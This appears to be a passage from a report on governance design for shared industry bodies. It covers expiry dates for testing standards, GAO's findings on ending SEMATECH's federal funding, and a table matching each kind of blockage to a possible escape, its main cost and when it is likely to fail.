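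A shared body could put an expiry date on a testing standard without any special hardware. The standard might lapse after two years unless all members agreed on a new one, though a majority could extend it for six months at a time. But this would put pressure only on members who would be worse off without a standard, since a company that wanted none could wait for it to lapse.

Public funding also needs an end date. GAO found that nobody had set criteria for ending SEMATECH's federal funding after the first five years. SEMATECH officials suggested continuing it until one of the largest members decided to leave, which would have let any one of those members end the subsidy for everyone.

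### Matching the escape to the blockage

The right escape depends on why the work has stopped, and a body may need more than one.

| What blocks the work | Possible escape | Main cost | When it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few members oppose what most want | Qualified majority | Some members must follow rules they voted against | Outvoted members can easily leave |
| A reluctant member has allies | Compensate the allies | Members learn that reluctance pays | The last opponent doesn't mind being alone |
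| Some members don't want to pay | Opt-in programmes | Contributors expect contracts or grants in return | The work needs a non-participant's model or data |
| Members' aims are too far apart | A smaller club | Less reach and legitimacy | The greatest danger comes from those outside |
| Members won't share secrets | A narrower mission | The original question goes unanswered | The new task matters too little |
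| Members support rival proposals | A neutral deciding vote after a delay | The weaker proposal may win | A member would rather have no agreement |
| A member benefits from the existing rule | An expiry date and a different fallback | A useful rule may lapse | The fallback suits the member that is blocking |
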